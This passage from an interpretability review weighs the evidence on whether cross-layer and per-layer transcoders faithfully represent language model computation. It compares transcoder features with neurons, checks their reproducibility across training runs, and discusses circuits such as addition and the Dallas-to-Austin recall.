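The known biases of the two designs make this less likely, though. Olah's toy model showed that even a single-layer transcoder can memorize a frequently repeated input. The MIT licence is such an input, so a PLT's bias would favour a feature for the whole licence. Instead, the PLT produced verb features that also work on new text. A CLT has the same bias towards memorizing, plus a bias towards skipping layers. Its graph might therefore have suggested pure memorization even if the network does not work that way, so it is not a severe test of the idea.

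The steering experiment confirms what the features write, but it doesn't establish that the network needs them to complete the licence. Layer 25 is the last in Gemma-2-2B, so a feature there can affect the answer only by directly raising or lowering the scores of particular words. The feature in layer 22 can do the same, and little computation follows it. Subtracting a vector that promotes present-tense verbs will make "sell" less likely and "selling" relatively more likely, even if the network doesn't normally compute verb form as a separate step.

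The features' activity is better evidence, because the PLT computes it from the original network's residual stream. Something in that stream distinguishes many lists of present-tense verbs from other text, and it is present for both the memorized licence and the invented one. Since the model can continue a list of verbs it has never seen, it must have some general mechanism for doing so. It is still uncertain how much that mechanism contributes when the model could produce the word from memory alone.

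A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that this CLT missed one feature, as any dictionary of limited size will. Lange replies that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, but one missing feature can't establish that. To test it, researchers could take a random sample of PLT features from the middle and late layers, keep those whose removal changes the model's answer, and count how many have a counterpart in a CLT of similar quality. They would also need to run the comparison in reverse, because PLTs miss features too.

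Lange also mentions that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. The team couldn't explain this finding, which is puzzling because such sequences should be the easiest for a lookup table. If this CLT reproduces the MIT licence poorly, its graph is less trustworthy on this prompt than on others. Publishing the share of influence from error nodes in both graphs would show whether the CLT has this problem.

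When cross-layer and per-layer transcoders disagree, methods that don't use a transcoder could provide a third result for comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through a network's own neurons and obtains results similar to those of a published CLT case study, so CLT graphs can agree with other methods. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports preliminary evidence from two open CLTs that features with strong cross-layer decoders tend to resemble the network's neurons least.

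Comparison with neurons can also reveal problems unrelated to skipping layers. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found that its CLT divided the task differently. One influential feature promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it supported "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years ending in roughly 06 to 14. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from the pressure on transcoders to be sparse, which applies to PLTs as well. A strange CLT circuit is therefore not always evidence against cross-layer connections.

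### Cutting the connection between layers

Lange and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to remove an earlier layer's contribution from a later layer's input and observe the effect. The researcher has to leave that contribution in the residual stream, because removing a neuron entirely would also remove its direct contribution to the output.

In an invented example, layer 1 writes 2 units of "Copenhagen" and layer 2 writes 2 units of something. A single CLT feature that writes to both layers can reproduce three quite different arrangements:

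| What layer 2 does | Normal result | Result if layer 2 can't read what layer 1 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the city from the input token and adds to the same concept | 4 Copenhagen | 4 Copenhagen |
| Amplifies what layer 1 wrote | 4 Copenhagen | 2 Copenhagen |
| Converts "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" | 2 Copenhagen, 2 Denmark | 2 Copenhagen |

The CLT feature would write the same amounts in all three cases, with or without the cut, so it correctly predicts the effect of the cut only in the first case. Both amplification and conversion fail the test, although many researchers would accept collapsing an amplifying chain. Lange and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the direction the later layer reads with the direction it writes. If the two are nearly perpendicular, the layer has computed something new, and a graph that omits it is missing a step.

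The cut was easy to make in the XOR network, where every value had its own direction. For the licence, a researcher would first have to find a direction that represents verb form. Taking it from the PLT would assume that the PLT's features are correct. A more neutral choice is the average difference in the residual stream between many lists of present-tense verbs and the same lists with "-ing" forms. The researcher would then run the unchanged licence through Gemma-2-2B and set activity along this direction to its "-ing" value, but only in the input to the late-layer MLPs.

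If the PLT account is right, those MLPs should stop promoting present-tense verbs, and "selling" should become more likely relative to "sell". If the CLT account is right, the cut should make little difference, because the features in layers 0 and 1 already determine what the late layers write. Rewriting the licence with "-ing" forms wouldn't distinguish between the accounts, since the text would no longer match the memorized version and the network might switch to another mechanism.

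The direction for verb form will overlap with other concepts, so the experiment should include equally large changes along random directions as a control. A null result would also need careful interpretation, because the network could recover the verb form by another route. Lange and colleagues tested the cut only in their toy network, and their evidence for the licence case comes from the activation and steering experiments. The abstract of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, as listed for ICML 2026, still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

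## Comparing transcoder features with neurons and across training runs

The dispute over the MIT licence is hard to settle while both graphs rely on features that exist only in a transcoder. Researchers can also check the features themselves. If a feature reflects how the network computes, it should correspond to something in the network's weights. It should also reappear when they retrain the transcoder from a different random starting point, because the network hasn't changed.

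In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski ran both checks on open models. Many of the features that passed were close copies of single neurons, the units transcoders were supposed to improve on.

### Features that copy neurons

The models they studied have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron reads the residual stream $x$ in two directions. The activation of neuron $i$ is

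$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i \qquad g_i = W_{gate}^{(i)}\, x \qquad u_i = W_{up}^{(i)}\, x$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A strongly active neuron therefore usually has a positive $g_i$. Its activation is then roughly $g_i u_i$, which can be strongly positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative cases as separate units.

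They also need a single input direction for each unit. A strongly active neuron is most sensitive to small input changes along $u_i W_{gate}^{(i)} + g_i W_{up}^{(i)}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i are both 3, this direction is $3(W_{gate}^{(i)} + W_{up}^{(i)})$. If $g_i$ is 3 and $u_i$ is −3, it is $3(W_{up}^{(i)} - W_{gate}^{(i)})$. The sum and the difference serve as the neuron's two encoders, and the vector it writes to the output is its decoder.

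A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both resemble those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. A feature can meet this threshold and still be quite a loose copy of the neuron, but chance can't explain the match. In Gemma 3 4B, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions and each MLP layer has 20,480 of these half-neuron units. The best match between a random direction and 20,480 other random directions in that space would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

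Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders, two of them cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features were a minority of every dictionary but were active much more often than other features. In the second half of each network, they accounted for 14% to 59% of feature activations, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share depends on the layer and the threshold. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with a threshold of 0.6, it rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

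Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. In the first third, they made up 33% or less. Labelled features near a graph's output, such as "say Austin", therefore often have a direct counterpart in the network, and more often than the features that first interpret the prompt.

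A transcoder feature can look monosemantic even if it copies a polysemantic neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active about a third as often as their neurons. The researchers also asked a language model to decide which of two units a text had activated. The model did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when the examples were each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Part of a transcoder's apparent advantage may therefore come from ignoring a neuron's weaker activations.

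### Responses to small changes

Two units can have similar weights without explaining much of what a layer does, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature:

$$J_{transcoder} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{T}$$

Here $e_f$ is the direction the feature reads and $d_f$ is the vector it writes. We can split the sum into neuron features and the remaining features, and compare each part with the MLP's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's cosine similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

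A sparse transcoder can't reach 1 on this measure. If an MLP responded equally strongly along 100 independent directions, a transcoder with 25 active features could score at most $\sqrt{25/100} = 0.5$. The researchers calculated the actual ceiling for six Gemma 3 transcoders. In late layers, the MLP's own neurons, pruned to the same number of active units, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. They came most of the way to the ceiling, so sparsity doesn't fully explain the transcoder's low score.

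This comparison favours neurons, because each one contributes an exact term of the MLP's own Jacobian. But a feature doesn't necessarily score lower because it combines several neurons. If ten neurons respond equally strongly and all their encoders and decoders are perpendicular, a copy of one neuron would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, with the group's Jacobian. A single feature whose encoder and decoder were the averages of all ten would score the same. The low score of the remaining features is therefore evidence that they respond differently from the layer they imitate.

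The evidence covers only very small changes because, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge, they measured faithfulness through Jacobians and not through interventions. A feature that scores poorly on this measure might still predict what happens when a researcher removes it.

### Retraining the dictionary

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders by encoder similarity and again by decoder similarity, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained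 nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features still had accurate labels, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was modestly worse, but only 2% of the features in one Gemma 2 autoencoder closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across training runs alongside reconstruction loss.

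Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In one pair with about 262,000 features each, only 8% of features recurred in the other run. About 89% of neuron features recurred, compared with roughly 3% of the rest. Expanding the dictionary to a million features increased the number that recurred only from about 20,400 to 22,000. They conclude that most features a transcoder reliably learns are neuron features.

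That conclusion depends on how they trained the transcoder. The pair above used TopK, which fixes the number of active features. The results differed for JumpReLU, the activation function in most of the open transcoders they examined.

| Transcoders with about 262,000 features | Neuron features | Features that recur in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main training code | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second training code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
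| JumpReLU, second training code | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report, but don't explain, that at least 54,000 JumpReLU features recurred across training runs without closely matching a neuron. These features could represent combinations of neurons that the network really uses, or a bias that both training runs share. Either way, features can be reproducible without resembling neurons, and the study's main conclusion links the two properties more closely than the JumpReLU results allow.

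### Traces of the random start

In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of non-neuron features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. The median for neuron features was near zero. A random direction contains no information about the network, so part of a typical non-neuron feature seems arbitrary.

This leftover part can also make two features look more different than they are. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction, but each encoder keeps a similarity of $c$ with its own random start. The two starting directions are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the trained encoders is about

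$$1 - c^2$$

At the median of 0.48 this gives 0.77, which passes the threshold of 0.7. If $c$ is above about 0.55, the pair fails even though both runs learned the same thing. The measured values of $c$ were spread almost evenly across the range, so many features could fail this way. In a JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most active features had turned well away from their starting directions, which may help explain why more of them recurred.

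Common interpretability tests may not distinguish learned features from nearly random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random start scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

Features that differ between training runs can also be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Removing the features that almost never recurred had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. But as a group, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run.

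Two graphs could therefore have different nodes even though the same group of directions matters in both. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies another source of disagreement for graphs built from TopK autoencoders. Transferring a graph to an autoencoder from another training run loses much of it if each run keeps only its own active features. The lost part lies on features just below the cutoff, so a node that seems missing from the second graph may have only narrowly missed selection.

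### Reconstruction against replacement

The neuron comparison also shows that good reconstruction and good replacement don't always go together. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a rival replacement model from neurons by keeping only the most active ones in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the neuron-based model's reconstruction error was initially above 100%, worse than always predicting the average output.

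They then trained a linear correction for each layer. If $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + b$$

With this correction, the neuron model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original network's than the transcoder models' were, although its reconstruction error was still substantially higher. Adding more trained terms reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the predictions. The neuron model also predicted better than transcoders in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the original model's next-token predictions.

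The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the neuron model's correction partly to match the original network's token probabilities and didn't add the same correction to the transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders and found that such training helps by itself, so it may account for some of the neurons' advantage. Giving both models the same correction would show how much.

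Replacement scores, which matter for reading circuits, also favored one set of transcoders over neurons. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs from neurons, but graphs from the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

### Removing the features for addition

Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a dictionary of about 131,000 transcoder features for those that write into the same small subspace as these neurons, and found 87. They subtracted the features' contributions from the original network's MLP output and measured how often the network still added correctly.

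| What the researchers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| 63 features closely aligned with neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed the features' contributions from the original network, which is good evidence that the group as a whole is necessary for addition. Removal was enough, without the large negative multiples that many steering experiments need. To show that the features are specific to addition, the researchers would also have to show that the same ablation leaves other skills intact.

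The evidence that only the neuron features matter is weaker. Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 44.6 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups could be working in parallel, like the two pathways to "basketball", in which case the 24 features make a real contribution that is noticeable only when the 63 are removed.

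The researchers chose features that write where the addition neurons write, so subtracting those features was likely to cancel much of the neurons' output. The result shows that the transcoder captured an important part of the computation, but because of this selection method, it does not show that the features divide the computation more accurately than the neurons do.

### Concepts that neurons mix together

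Transcoders have a clearer advantage with specific concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", each of which makes up a small share of all text. For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

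The transcoders' advantage over neurons depends heavily on how they are trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder scored 2.6% and one trained to work at several dictionary sizes scored 21.7%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Small groups of neurons could also detect the pairs accurately, so the information was present in the network. The test doesn't show whether the network uses "social security" as a unit in its later computation.

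In a second example, a prompt asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder of one of these features was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons, with a similarity of 0.85 to that sum and 0.73 to the best single neuron. However, the Gemma Scope transcoder had a feature that copied the first neuron, including its response to "transparent", so transcoders don't always separate mixed meanings.

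### Features that write across layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features with strong cross-layer decoders tended to resemble neurons least in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its total squared decoder length that went to later layers. A feature that wrote vectors of equal length to its own layer and three later ones would have a share of 75%. The correlation between this share and the encoder's similarity to its closest neuron ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the model and layer.

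The researchers see this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation, which would support the concerns of Lange and colleagues. The evidence is indirect, because a CLT feature is supposed to combine work that several neurons do in different layers, and a feature that did this correctly might not closely resemble any of them. A more direct test of the features that rely most on cross-layer writing would be to cut the connections between layers, as Lange and colleagues did in their toy network.

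The other results come mainly from per-layer transcoders on dense models, which run every token through the same MLP neurons. Most leading open models instead send each token through a few of many smaller MLPs, called experts. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the top text for the neuron that best detected the word pair contained it 20.1% of the time. The case for transcoders may therefore be weaker there.

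### Tracing circuits without a transcoder

If neurons are reasonable units, researchers should be able to trace circuits through them directly. Aryaman Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They first tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when they set everything else to its average activity. When they instead set the circuit to its average activity, the preference almost disappeared. The circuit's neurons are therefore close to sufficient, in the circuit-evaluation sense, and necessary as a group.

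Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, just before the second matrix mixes them, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, these circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. The comparison didn't include transcoders.

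They then traced how a chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with clear descriptions from 257 influential ones. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

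This supports the two-step account without using a transcoder, although the two studies aren't fully independent. Both held attention and normalization fixed when estimating influence, and Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand when the earlier circuit was already known. Also, steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Still, the "Texas" neurons are part of the original network, so a transcoder can't have created them.

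### Replication across animals and methods

In neuroscience, a second animal and a second method test different things. Flood et al. and Shiu et al. used different methods on different flies and disagreed about whether the Fdg neuron is necessary for feeding. Because both teams could identify the neuron, their disagreement was about what it does, which further experiments could address.

Retraining a transcoder is a more basic check than studying a second fly, because it tests only the measuring instrument. If a feature doesn't recur, researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment on it. They would first have to check whether the new transcoder represents the same activity with several other features, as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest it might.

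The neuron study of the Dallas circuit used a different model as well as a different method from the CLT study, so their agreement suggests that two-step recall is common among language models. It doesn't confirm the particular features or connections in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because another network could carry out the same broad steps differently. To test that graph, researchers would need to trace the same prompt in that model with a retrained CLT and with neurons, then check whether silencing the "Texas" units each method finds has the same effect on the answer.
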